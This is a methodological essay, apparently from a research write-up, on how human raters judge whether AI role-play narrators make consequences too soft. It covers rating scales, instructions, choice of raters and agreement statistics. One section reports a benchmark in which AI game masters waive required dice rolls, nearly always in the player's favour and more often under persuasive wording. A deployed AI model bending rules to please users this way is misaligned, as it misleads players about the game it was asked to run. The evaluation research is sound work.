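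The researchers attribute the disagreement to the dollar scale. It has no upper limit and no agreed reference point, so each person has to decide how many dollars a given level of anger is worth. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) compares this to asking people to rate the brightness of lights, where they disagree until someone gives them a reference light.

Choosing an outcome in a role-play seems to involve the same kind of conversion. Raters might all agree that the leap from the train was very reckless, say five out of six, but have no rule for whether a five should lead to a sprained ankle, a broken leg or death. A three-way verdict has fixed ends and labels, like the punishment scale. But to say "too soft", a rater must first decide what would have been harsh enough, which is closer to naming a sum on the dollar scale.

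The high correlations are between the median answers of groups of twelve people, so they don't show that two individual raters would agree closely. Sunstein and colleagues note that answers still varied considerably among people within each demographic group.

The study also found a small difference in threshold between men and women. They ranked the cases almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97 on punishment, but women gave higher ratings on average, by 0.37 points for punishment and 0.52 for outrage.

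When two raters have different thresholds, their disagreements go in one direction. Carla and Dev disagree about all three versions of the train jump, and each time Carla wants something worse to happen. If she also wants something worse in the haunted house, the bar fight and the comic heist, the simplest explanation is that her threshold is higher than his. This consistency also lets statistical models estimate each rater's threshold and adjust for it.

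### Villains and player characters

The experiments on punishment are a limited guide to role-play, because in all of them the person who suffers has done something wrong. The investigator on the train only made a rash decision while chasing a suspect, and his player probably likes him.

Raney and Bryant's theory builds on the finding that audiences enjoy seeing good things happen to characters they like and bad things happen to characters they dislike, which implies that a rater's preferred severity can depend on the character. Readers who expected to enjoy an office thief's excessive punishment might not enjoy seeing an investigator break a leg. A rater who favours long prison sentences might be quite gentle with a brave character, and empathy might pull raters towards mercy more strongly for that character than for a villain.

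The word "deserve" also changes meaning. A thief deserves punishment because stealing is wrong, but someone who jumps from a train "deserves" a broken leg only in the sense that such jumps tend to break legs. Ana is thinking about what happens to real people, not making a moral judgement.

Lewis describes a slightly more relevant experiment, in which adults read stories where a caring character suffered undeserved consequences. Readers took longer to respond to those stories, and Lewis and colleagues interpreted the delay as a sign that readers were weighing a conflict. We can't tell from this how much suffering readers would have accepted.

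So this research is a safer guide to how raters judge outcomes than to how severe they want those outcomes to be. It would be a mistake to predict from it that raters will prefer harsh outcomes, or proportionate ones. People compare an outcome with an ideal, their ideals differ, and the ending they prefer may not be the one they enjoy most or find most meaningful. None of that obviously depends on the sufferer being a villain, although nobody seems to have checked it for player characters.

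### What the genre demands

"Grim investigative horror" is less specific than it sounds. Ben expects slow ruin, Carla expects sudden death, and Dev expects dread, and each can point to good stories that work that way.

Genres can have their own standards. *The Spiral of Violence* (Lachlan, Tamborini and colleagues, 2009) analysed professional wrestling and found that most violent exchanges were "over-retributive", meaning the reprisal exceeded the provocation. This was true both of characters the audience was supposed to like and of those it wasn't. Someone who knows wrestling will expect a wrestler to answer an insult by hitting his opponent with a folding chair, while someone who doesn't may find that excessive. The study counted what wrestling contains, so it doesn't show whether fans think such reprisals are right or are just used to them.

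Raters may also bring standards from different media. In Tamborini and colleagues' experiment, realism influenced which films people wanted to see (a share of 47) more than which games they wanted to play (38). The researchers suggest that people may compare films with real life but games with other games. That would be roughly the difference between Ana, who thinks of real falls, and Ben, who thinks of other horror stories. A rater who learned horror from films and one who learned it at a gaming table could disagree in the same way without realising why.

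Unlike a difference in threshold, this produces disagreement that varies with the genre. Ben and Carla might agree about nearly every outcome in light adventure but disagree about horror. Or Ben might want harsher outcomes than Carla in a war story and milder ones in a ghost story. If a researcher pooled all the genres, those differences could cancel out, and the two raters would appear to have the same threshold and a lot of random disagreement.

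### Genre against the player's preference

In the train jump, the story is grim and the player accepts that characters may die. The stated genre and the user preference are therefore broadly consistent, so raters don't have to choose between them.

Suppose the player had instead said, "I'd like to keep this investigator for a long campaign." Ana might still find bruises too soft for horror, while Ben might put the player's wish first and accept the bruises he rejected before. They could agree about what suits horror and what the player wants, yet give different verdicts because they weigh the two differently.

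Lewis's experiment offers slight evidence that such weights are easy to shift. Half of the children heard a version of the fairy tale in which the princes' mother teaches her sons early on that a good king forgives. The other half heard her teach that a good king punishes fairly. Among the older children, average enjoyment of the equitable ending was 4.16 out of 5 after the lesson about forgiveness and 3.41 after the lesson about fairness. Their enjoyment of the harsh ending was higher after the lesson about fairness, averaging 3.77 compared with 3.42 after the lesson about forgiveness.

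This is weak evidence, because the overall effect only just reached statistical significance and a lesson in fair punishment oddly made children enjoy the fair punishment less. Still, it suggests taking care with the layout of rating forms. Raters may give the genre more weight than the player's preference if the genre is in a bold heading and the preference is in a line at the bottom.

Raters who weigh genre and player preference differently should disagree mostly in scenarios where the two conflict. To test this, a study has to include scenarios where they align and scenarios where they conflict, such as grim horror for a player who welcomes the character's death and for one who wants the character to live. If two raters agree on the first kind but disagree on the second, they probably weigh genre and preference differently.

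### What happens next

An outcome is one moment in a continuing story. Raney and Bryant point out that punishment in crime drama often comes in stages. In their example, the police arrest an offender in one scene, the offender goes free on a technicality in another, and a relative of the victim later murders the offender. A viewer who stopped after the second scene would think the story had let the offender off. Raney and Bryant treat the whole sequence as the statement about justice.

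Raters who see a single outcome have to imagine what happens next. Suppose the narrator gives the investigator bruises and the chase continues. One rater assumes the bruises are the only consequence and calls the outcome too soft. Another guesses that the bruised investigator is about to run into something much worse and calls it correct. Ben and Dev disagree about the broken leg because they too imagine different continuations. Ben likes it because he imagines it hurting for the rest of the story, while Dev dislikes it because he imagines the investigator lying in a hospital bed while the story goes on elsewhere.

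The experts in Hasan and colleagues' police simulations agreed least about emotional arcs, even though they had the entire conversation. Someone who sees only the outcome has to guess the arc before judging it.

When raters disagree because they are guessing what happens next, their agreement improves if they see more of the story. A researcher can test for this by showing some raters only the outcome and others the outcome with the next few turns, then comparing agreement in the two groups. Raters' written comments often reveal these guesses too. For example, a rater who writes "He'll be out of action for weeks" is predicting something that isn't in the text of the outcome.

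Showing raters more turns can change their average verdict as well as how much they agree. If a model narrates mild outcomes but gives them serious consequences later, raters who see single outcomes will call it softer than raters who see whole scenes. If it narrates a broken leg but has the investigator sprinting two turns later, raters who see single outcomes will call it harsher than those who see the whole scene.

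### The same rater on another day

Finally, the same rater's verdicts vary from one occasion to the next. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein write in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (2021) that a judge's mood, tiredness and even the weather have modest but detectable effects on criminal sentences. Such factors presumably also affect how severe a rater thinks a fictional injury should be.

A rater's verdict probably also depends on what they have just read. Sunstein and colleagues expected people who saw a single case, with no others for comparison, to place it towards the middle of the scale, and they report that this added a modest amount of arbitrariness. By the same logic, Ana's first verdict of the day may be closer to the middle than her fortieth. After reading ten deaths in a row, she might also rate a broken leg as milder than she otherwise would.

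This kind of inconsistency has no consistent direction, so if Ana rates the train jump twice, she is as likely to become stricter as more lenient. She will change her mind mostly about outcomes near the edges of her latitude. Ben might waver over whether a sprained wrist is severe enough, but he is unlikely to start accepting death as an outcome.

The only way to measure how consistent raters are with themselves is to give them some of the same outcomes again, after enough time that they've forgotten their answers. This consistency limits how well different raters can agree. Suppose Ana gives her usual verdict 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. She will match her own earlier answer on about 81% of repeats. A second rater with the same views and the same consistency would also match her about 81% of the time, so nobody should expect two real people to do better.

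Repeats also help separate real inconsistency from inattention, which is a problem for studies of hypothetical cases in general. In one such study, cited in Kahneman's article on noise, 208 federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 cases. Uhl, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, doubts that busy judges pay much attention to such cases, since their answers don't affect them or any real defendant. Raters of fictional train accidents have even less at stake. A rater who contradicts themselves only on borderline outcomes is probably doing the job properly, but one who calls the investigator's death too soft on Monday and too harsh on Thursday probably wasn't paying attention.

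## Writing the question and choosing the raters

A rating form can remove the disagreement that comes from raters guessing what the question means, but it can't make Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev want the same story. Whoever designs the study controls the scale, the instructions and the choice of raters.

### One question or two

Food companies ask a very similar question about sweetness and saltiness. Rothman and Parker (2009), in *Just-About-Right (JAR) Scales*, describe a scale that measures an attribute against each taster's own ideal. The midpoint means "just about right", and the two ends mean too little and too much. The scale usually has three, five or seven options, and according to Popper and Kroll, in *Goldilocks would approve*, people find it easy to use. For the train jump, it might look like this:

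> The investigator jumps from a moving train without looking and breaks a leg. For this story and this player, is that outcome much too soft, a little too soft, about right, a little too harsh or much too harsh?

Critics object that such a question measures both how strong the attribute is and whether the person finds that strength acceptable. When Dev answers "much too harsh", we can't tell whether he sees the broken leg as a disaster or sees it as a moderate injury but wanted something milder.

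The alternative is *ideal scaling*, in which people rate the product and their ideal on the same scale, and the researcher compares the two. Goldman and Mazur (2009), in *Appendix Z*, describe this as separating liking from the judgement of intensity. In role-play it makes sense to ask for a range rather than a single ideal, because raters usually accept more than one outcome:

> 1. How bad is this outcome for the investigator, from 0 (unharmed) to 10 (dead or gone for good)?
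> 2. On the same scale, what are the mildest and the harshest results of the leap you would have accepted for this story and this player?

An outcome below the range is too soft, and one above it is too harsh. The four raters might answer like this about the broken leg.

| Rater | How bad it is | Range they would accept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 to 10 | correct |
| Ben | 5 | 4 to 7 | correct |
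| Carla | 5 | 9 to 10 | too soft |
| Dev | 9 | 1 to 4 | too harsh |

Carla agrees with Ana about how severe the injury is but wants a worse one. Dev disagrees with Ana on both questions, and even if someone convinced him that the leg injury was only a 5, he would still find it too harsh. Asking a single question would not have revealed these differences.

Food researchers have compared the two methods using 20 versions of a coffee-flavoured milk drink. They randomly assigned 132 people to just-about-right scales and 129 to ideal scales. Each person tasted four of the drinks, rated how much they liked each one, and judged its sweetness, thickness, milk flavour and coffee flavour. Fixing everybody's ideal at the midpoint did not affect how far the drinks fell short of people's ideals or exceeded them, although the researchers had suspected it would distort the answers. With both methods, they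 found that sweetness and coffee flavour were the main influences on liking.

So asking two questions probably won't change the overall result much. But this was an easy test for the single scale, because the average ideal was within five points of the midpoint of 50 for every attribute except coffee flavour, where it was 57.2. In grim horror, a rater's ideal may be near the end of the scale. Carla's range reaches 10, so she can never call the outcome of this jump too harsh.

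The researchers also discarded 15 of the 129 people who used ideal scales because their ideals varied too much from one drink to the next. A role-play study can't copy that check exactly, since a sensible rater's ideal should change with the scenario. But it can show a rater the same jump from a train twice, first ending in bruises and much later ending in a death. If the range of outcomes she would accept changes a lot, she is probably adjusting her standard to fit what she has just read.

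### What people ask for and what they enjoy

Both methods assume that people know what they want. Popper and Kroll describe a lemonade experiment in which the just-about-right scale put the best sugar level at about 9.5%, while liking ratings put it at about 10.5%. A separate group that tasted both preferred the sweeter one. *Maximizing overall liking results in a superior product to minimizing deviations*, an experiment with 388 people, found a similar gap with ideal scales for coffee-flavoured milk. People said they wanted stronger coffee than they turned out to like.

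Players who ask for grim horror might be like those coffee drinkers. A model that spares their characters could please them while ignoring what they asked for. That is still consequence softening under the definition used here, because the standard is the player's stated preference. Whether it is bad is a separate question, and researchers who want to answer it should ask players how much they enjoyed the outcome as well as whether it fitted.

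The order of those questions matters. According to Popper and Kroll, tasters who also answered just-about-right questions about four dairy desserts rated their overall liking differently from tasters who rated only their liking. Plain questions about intensity did not have that effect. A question about enjoyment should therefore come before the appropriateness verdict. A question about severity should also come before the verdict, but it can probably go on either side of the enjoyment question.

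Some words also bias answers in one direction. Popper and Kroll expect many people to say that orange juice needs more "fresh orange flavor" whatever the recipe, and that coffee is too bitter even when they like it. "Too soft" could bias horror fans in the same way, since they may not want to admit to liking gentle horror. A simple test is to give half of the raters "too mild" and "too severe" instead and check whether their verdicts differ from those of the other half.

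Food researchers also tend to accept disagreement among tasters. In *A Regression Approach to Penalty Analysis*, Parcon reports that of 127 tasters, 46% found a product's overall flavour just right, 22% found it too weak and 31% found it too strong. The two dissatisfied groups liked the product much less, giving it 5.5 and 5.1 out of 9, compared with 7.1 from the satisfied group. Averaging the flavour answers would hide this difference and suggest that the flavour was nearly perfect. By convention, product developers ignore a complaint that comes from fewer than 20% of tasters, and they rank the rest by how much liking drops.

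Role-play researchers could borrow the idea of asking raters how much a misfit matters. If a third of raters call an outcome too soft, their complaint is much weaker if they say it barely affected the story than if they say it ruined the scene. The share of "too soft" verdicts is the same in both cases, and Popper and Kroll warn that it also doesn't show how large a change would fix the problem.

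On balance, I-style questionnaires with many items are a poor trade here.

Forms that ask raters to agree or disagree with a string of statements like "I found the outcome fair" take time and never produce a verdict. It is better to ask raters how bad each outcome is, then ask for their verdict, and ask about acceptable ranges only for a subset of scenarios. The answers about severity and acceptable ranges help explain the verdict.

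### What to tell raters

Short instructions may barely increase agreement among raters. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
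| A request to apply criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| A request to apply criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People given a short definition agreed with each other no more than people asked for their own opinion, and both groups tended to disagree about the same posts. Apparently, those given the definition kept using their own views. A one-line definition of "too soft" would probably fail in the same way.

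Röttger and colleagues argue that researchers should choose between two aims, because data collected without choosing serves neither. Under *descriptive* instructions, raters express their own beliefs, so disagreement is part of the result. Under *prescriptive* instructions, raters apply one stated belief, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap.

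In a study of softening, the instructions should fix the meaning of "correct", the information raters use and the rule for conflicts, because disagreement about these is of little interest. They should leave the threshold to the raters. If the instructions require a reckless jump in a horror story to cause a lasting injury, raters will agree very well, but the study will only show whether the model follows the researcher's rule.

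Here are a vague and a precise set of instructions for the train jump.

| | Vague | Precise |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | This is a horror story. | This is grim investigative horror. In stories like this, careless risks have left characters shaken, crippled or dead. |
| Preference | The player likes danger. | Before play, the player wrote: "My character can die." |
| Conflict | (nothing) | If the genre and the player's words point in different directions, follow the player's words. |
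| Context | Read the passage. | You will see the six turns before the jump, then the outcome. Don't assume that worse is coming. |
| Question | Was the outcome appropriate? | Was the outcome too soft, correct or too harsh for this story and this player? "Correct" means fitting, which may not be what you would enjoy most. |
| Way out | (nothing) | If you can't tell, choose "cannot tell" and write what you would need to know. |

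The examples of outcomes probably have the most influence. They give raters a common reference point, like the reference light in Sunstein's comparison, but they also reflect what whoever chose them counts as severe. A list that contains only deaths makes a broken leg look lenient. The examples should cover the range of what happens in the genre, and ideally come from several game masters or published adventures rather than from the researcher.

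The form should quote the player's stated preference because a paraphrase can settle the point in dispute. Changing "characters may die" to "the player wants a deadly game" would favor Carla's view over Dev's. If there is a real player, the researcher can ask what they meant and show raters the answer.

The rule for conflicts between the player's request and the genre's conventions could favour either one. Following the player is easier to defend, since the player can reasonably ask for an exception to the conventions, which can still apply to everything the player didn't mention. A researcher who wants to learn how people weigh the two should leave the rule out.

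The claim being tested should determine how much of the story raters see. For a claim about single outcomes, raters need only the earlier turns, any dice result and the outcome itself. If the claim is that players never face lasting consequences, raters also need to see later turns.

The form should include a "cannot tell" option. Without it, a rater who lacks information will probably choose "correct" because it looks like the safest answer, and that would make the model look better than it is. Some raters will choose "cannot tell" to avoid hard decisions, so the form should ask them what information is missing. Researchers should report these answers separately and rewrite any scenario that gets a lot of them.

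The form can also ask raters what they based each verdict on. *Let Guidelines Guide You (2024)* proposes that raters record which guideline they relied on for each item, because most studies lose that information. A rater could tick "genre", "the player's words" or "what would really happen". If Ana ticks the last one every time, the researcher will know that she is judging realism and can decide whether the instructions should allow it.

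### Who should rate

Different groups of raters can answer different questions, and none of them can answer every question a study might ask.

| Raters | A question they can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The player | Did I get the kind of risk I asked for? | One per character, and attached to that character |
| Experienced game masters | Would a competent game master have done this? | May share the habits of one game or community |
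| Readers of the genre | Does this fit stories of this kind? | May overlook the player's wishes |
| General crowd workers | How bad does this look to an ordinary reader? | May not know the genre, and may reward clear prose |

Only the player knows what they wanted. Most of the nine players who tested the game master built by Berlaimont and colleagues said the model often failed to understand the intentions behind their actions, a problem that someone reading the transcript might never have noticed.

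Outsiders are often poor at recovering what a participant thought or felt. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared writers' own labels for the emotions in their texts with other people's labels. It found significant limitations in the outsiders' labels, though outsiders did better when they were demographically similar to the writer. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) told outsiders to judge conversations as if they were the users. That instruction is sensible for role-play too, but it doesn't tell raters what the participant actually thought or felt.

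Players can also answer the two-part question about their own games. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) had eleven people hold 200 conversations with models and then say, turn by turn, what the model had done and what they would have preferred. Eleven other models then tried to predict those answers. Each was right about what the original model had done at least 83% of the time, but did worse on what the person preferred, with scores from 77% to 83%. The gap is small and the predictors were models rather than human raters, but the result fits the idea that outsiders can judge how bad an outcome is more easily than how bad the player wanted it to be.

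Relying on players has two drawbacks, though. Only one person made the request, so nobody else has the same standing to agree or disagree. A player who has just lost a favourite investigator may also call the death too harsh out of disappointment, despite having agreed to it. Researchers therefore have to measure inter-rater agreement among other people, and can then use the player's verdict to check whether those people are agreeing on the right thing.

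General crowd workers may answer a different question from the one on the form. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, had 124 crowd workers read 200 conversations and score them on 18 qualities. The scores for many of these qualities merged into a single impression of how good the conversation was. In a role-play study, raters might mark a bruise "correct" because the paragraph describing it is vivid and well written.

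Raters' expertise can affect which text they prefer as well as how much they agree. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, showed pairs of short literary excerpts, one by a trained writer and one by a model, to 28 people from graduate creative writing programmes and 516 other graduates. When the models worked from prompts alone, the creative writing group strongly preferred the human excerpts, while the other graduates preferred the models'. The creative writing group also agreed more about writing quality, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08 for the other graduates.

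General readers chose the model's excerpt only 50% to 62% of the time, so lopsided answers don't explain the low figure. Their tastes may have varied. *Can Good Writing Be Generative? (2026)* adds that experts often gave similar reasons for their choices, whereas lay judges tended to praise writing that flowed well or was easy to follow, qualities that have little to do with whether a broken leg is a severe enough outcome.

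Experts agree with each other more than other raters do, but this doesn't by itself show that they are better raters, because part of the agreement may come from shared training. Experienced game masters who learned from the same rulebook could agree that a death is fitting while most players of the genre disagree. The trained readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study had also written the human excerpts, although none judged their own.

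Experts don't always apply a stable standard, either. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals generated from patents. When experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. Lin and colleagues don't say how many scores they compared, and the percentages would fit a sample as small as eight, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

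The experts also wrote down their criteria, and a small language model was then adjusted to imitate each expert. Adding the written criteria to the expert's background made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so some may be rationalisations. The result may also reflect the small model more than the experts. Still, it is a reason not to build guidelines just by asking a veteran game master for their rules. Asking for verdicts on 30 example outcomes would probably reveal more.

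Lin and colleagues conclude that experts often disagree because they hold different but reasonable standards. If that is true of game masters, hiring them as raters will narrow the range of verdicts but won't eliminate disagreement.

For most claims about softening, the best main panel is people who run games and know the stated genre, with players judging their own games where possible. Crowd workers are useful for rating severity alone. Researchers should report each group's ratings separately.

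### Raising agreement with stricter guidelines

Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines raised agreement between raters from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78, so a team that wants high agreement can probably get it. But another team could use different guidelines and get high agreement on different verdicts.

In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) split twelve researchers into six pairs to rate chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on appropriateness, amount of information and how human the reply seemed. Each pair wrote its own guidelines, rated 50 replies, discussed the disagreements and tried again, aiming for an average kappa of 0.7.

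Two of the pairs rated the same replies repeatedly until they reached the target. The other four rated new replies each time, and none reached it. In the two successful pairs, partners agreed more with each other than with the other pair on all three qualities. One pair judged how informative a reply was by its specificity, the other by its length and factual correctness. Lee and colleagues compare this to common law, where each country builds up its own precedents.

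They then gave each pair's guidelines to crowd workers. For the four pairs that had missed the target, average kappa between workers was as follows.

| Quality | Same guidelines | Different guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Amount of information | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| How human it seemed | 0.37 | 0.22 |

This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks because it depends on one pair whose guidelines produced unusually high agreement. Without that pair, the gap disappears for appropriateness and information, and only a modest one remains for how human the replies seemed. The small gap for appropriateness gives little reassurance about severity ratings in role-play, because the pairs mostly took "appropriate" to mean that a reply made sense in context. Deciding whether an injury is severe enough requires a threshold, as does deciding whether a reply is informative enough.

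Raters who agree well in a pilot may still disagree on the main task. Lee and colleagues admitted only crowd workers who reached a kappa above 0.7 with the researchers on a trial batch. On the main task, workers using the same guidelines had a kappa as low as 0.09 on the amount of information.

In role-play, one team might agree that any broken bone is severe enough for horror, while another might agree that an outcome is too soft unless it changes what the character can do for the rest of the story. Both could report a kappa of 0.8, but only the second would find that the model softens consequences. Strict guidelines give a clear and repeatable answer, but that answer depends on the judgment of the people who wrote them. The best way to guard against this is to publish the guidelines in full, have a second team write its own without seeing the first set, and report how often the model is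 "too soft" under each.

### Raising agreement by keeping only clear cases

The other approach is to leave out anything that raters would dispute. In their test of dice rolls in the investigative horror game *Call of Cthulhu*, Chen and colleagues left out social skills such as persuasion and intimidation, because game masters handle those very differently depending on the characters and the dramatic pacing. They kept 16 physical, professional, combat and investigative skills.

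Language models wrote the scenarios, and people with experience of the game checked them. A second game master reviewed every case independently, and a third checked a random tenth. Chen and colleagues kept cases that required a roll only if several game masters agreed on them, and added routine, risk-free actions that needed no roll.

On average, the 22 models waived 9.26% of the required rolls and called for a roll on only 0.08% of the routine actions. The share of waived rolls ranged from 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 21.2% for GPT-5.4. Nearly all of the mistakes favoured the player, and disagreement among game masters about the cases can't explain them.

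The imbalance is partly due to the design. The routine actions carried no risk, so little in them would prompt a model to call for a roll, whereas in many of the cases that required one, the player's wording presented success as likely or already achieved. Models made errors in 3.6% of cases when players stated their actions plainly and in 17.1% when players used the most persuasive kind of wording. But even the errors on plain statements were nearly all lenient, so persuasion can't fully explain the imbalance.

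Careful checking also didn't make the cases equally clear. With plain wording, models waived 0.34% of the required rolls in scenarios written by one model and 6.71% in those written by another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of these errors may come from ambiguous scenarios or labels.

This method excludes most of the cases where people suspect softening. The benchmark doesn't test what a game master does after a failed roll. A similar study of outcomes would keep cases such as an investigator who falls from an aeroplane without a parachute and lands with a sore ankle. It would have to drop all three versions of the train jump, because the four raters didn't reach a unanimous verdict on any of them.

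A model could get clear cases like the aeroplane right and still choose the mildest defensible outcome whenever the right severity was debatable. That would be a serious form of softening, and clear cases would miss it. Clear cases are better for showing that a model makes obvious mistakes in one direction than for estimating how often it is too soft.

Researchers also need to disclose when they removed the disputed cases. If they discard the outcomes that raters disagreed about and then calculate agreement on the rest, the figure will be high because of that selection. A separate panel should pick out the clear cases in advance. The main raters can then judge every outcome, and the study can report its results for clear and disputed outcomes side by side.

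## Computing agreement and reading the figure

A rating study usually sums up its raters' agreement in a single number, called a coefficient, and the suspense ratings showed how much that number depends on the coefficient. To see where the differences come from, suppose that two raters each judge the same 100 outcomes:

| First rater ↓ / Second rater → | Too soft | Correct | Too harsh | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
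| Too soft | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Correct | 10 | 30 | 5 | 45 |
| Too harsh | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 40 | 45 | 15 | 100 |

The first rater called 40 outcomes too soft, and the second rater agreed about 30 of them.

### Percent agreement and kappa

*Percent agreement* is the number of matching verdicts divided by the number of outcomes. The matches lie on the diagonal (30 + 30 + 10), so percent agreement here is 70%. It works for any kind of answer and is easy to understand, but it includes matches that occur by chance.

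*Cohen's kappa* corrects for luck, and it fits two raters whose possible answers have no order:

> kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is calculated from how often each rater gives each answer. Both raters say "too soft" 40% of the time, so they would both say it about the same outcome 16% of the time by chance (0.40 × 0.40). The same calculation gives 20.25% for "correct" and 2.25% for "too harsh", for a total of 38.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.385) ÷ (1 − 0.385), or 0.51, which means the raters' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

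*Fleiss' kappa* extends this to three or more raters. The formula is the same, but observed agreement is now the share of all pairs of verdicts that match, and expected agreement is calculated from all raters' pooled answers. For the train jump, 33% of the pairs match and expected agreement is 35%, so Fleiss' kappa is −0.02.

### Why the order of the verdicts matters

Carla called the broken leg too soft, Ana called it correct and Dev called it too harsh. Carla's verdict is further from Dev's than from Ana's, but both kinds of kappa above treat the two disagreements as equal. Because the verdicts are ordered, a suitable coefficient would count a two-step disagreement as worse than a one-step one.

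*Weighted kappa* does this for two raters:

> weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement), with each disagreement multiplied by a weight

Linear weights count a one-step disagreement as half of a two-step one, and quadratic weights count it as a quarter. All 30 disagreements in the table are one-step disagreements. By chance, the raters would be one step apart on 49.5% of outcomes and two steps apart on 12%.

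- **Linear weights:** observed disagreement is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15, and expected disagreement is 0.495 × 0.5 + 0.12 = 0.3675. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.3675 = 0.59.
- **Quadratic weights:** the same steps give 1 − 0.075 ÷ 0.24375 = 0.69.

*Krippendorff's alpha* has the same form, 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement). It allows any number of raters and can handle missing ratings, so it suits a study in which each rater sees only some of the outcomes. It also has versions for different kinds of data. For one set of ratings, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) reports an alpha of 0.743 when the ratings are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as evenly spaced numbers.

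The ordinal version of alpha, for ranks, measures the distance between two verdicts by counting the answers that lie between them, plus half of the answers at each end. The two raters gave 200 answers in all, of which 80 were "too soft", 90 "correct" and 30 "too harsh". The distance is therefore 40 + 45 = 85 from "too soft" to "correct", 45 + 15 = 60 from "correct" to "too harsh", and 40 + 90 + 15 = 145 from "too soft" to "too harsh". The formula weights each disagreement by the square of its distance, which gives an alpha of 0.68.

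Software doesn't always use that definition. The R package *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021) treats neighbouring ranks as equally far apart, which would give 0.69 for these verdicts. The difference is tiny here, but it can be larger when raters seldom use one of the answers.

The *intraclass correlation* is for numerical ratings, such as severity from 0 to 10:

> intraclass correlation = variance between outcomes ÷ (variance between outcomes + variance within outcomes)

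Variance within outcomes is how much raters differ about the same outcome. If we number the three verdicts 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 0.69 for one rater. For the average of *k* raters, it is *k* × r ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × r), where r is the correlation for one rater. This gives 0.82 for two raters. Some versions of this coefficient ignore a constant difference between raters, as an ordinary correlation does, so a study of severity should use a version that measures absolute agreement.

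| Coefficient | When it fits | Value for the 100 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any answers, alongside another coefficient | 70% |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered answers | 0.51 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more raters, unordered answers | 0.51 |
| Linear-weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered answers | 0.59 |
| Ordinal alpha | Any number of raters, ordered answers, gaps allowed | 0.68 |
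| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered answers, large gaps count much more | 0.69 |
| Intraclass correlation, one rater | Numerical ratings | 0.69 |
| Intraclass correlation, average of two raters | Numerical ratings that the study will average | 0.82 |

Readers can learn almost nothing from "agreement of 0.69" unless the report names the coefficient. For most studies of appropriateness verdicts, ordinal alpha is the best default.

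Ordinal measures have a serious drawback for claims about softening, though. They count a disagreement between "too soft" and "correct" as minor because the answers are neighbours, but that distinction determines whether a model is judged soft. Researchers should therefore also merge "correct" and "too harsh" into "not soft" and compute plain kappa. For these 100 outcomes, agreement is then 80% and kappa is 0.58.

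### When nearly every answer is "too soft"

Here are two studies of 100 outcomes, each with two raters, that show how far lopsided answers can lower kappa.

| | Balanced study | Lopsided study |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "soft" | 40 | 80 |
| Only the first rater says "soft" | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second rater says "soft" | 10 | 10 |
| Both say "not soft" | 40 | 0 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
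| Expected agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

In the lopsided study, each rater calls 90% of the outcomes soft, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance, slightly more than the 80% observed. Kappa can therefore be near zero even when a model's outcomes really are soft nearly everywhere.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found that it becomes noticeable once the more common answer passes about 60%. For example, when eight raters tested *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* on medical records, they agreed 97% of the time on one item, but Fleiss' kappa for that item was only 0.027.

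Weighting kappa doesn't solve the problem. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal summaries, two raters gave the summaries the same score for form 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Both linear-weighted and quadratic-weighted kappa were still −0.11.

If only one rater calls every outcome soft, kappa is exactly zero, however often the other rater agrees. If both raters call every outcome soft, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) nevertheless reports a kappa of 0.00 for an item on which two raters agreed in all 14 cases. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, recommend reporting the counts and marking the coefficient as not available.

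Some researchers switch to *Gwet's AC1*, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two possible answers, the estimate is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the overall share of one answer. This estimate shrinks as answers become lopsided. AC1 is 0.60 for the balanced study and 0.76 for the lopsided one.

Statisticians disagree about whether this is an improvement. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) summarises the dispute. Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, as if raters had made every one at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to achieve when the things being rated are very similar.

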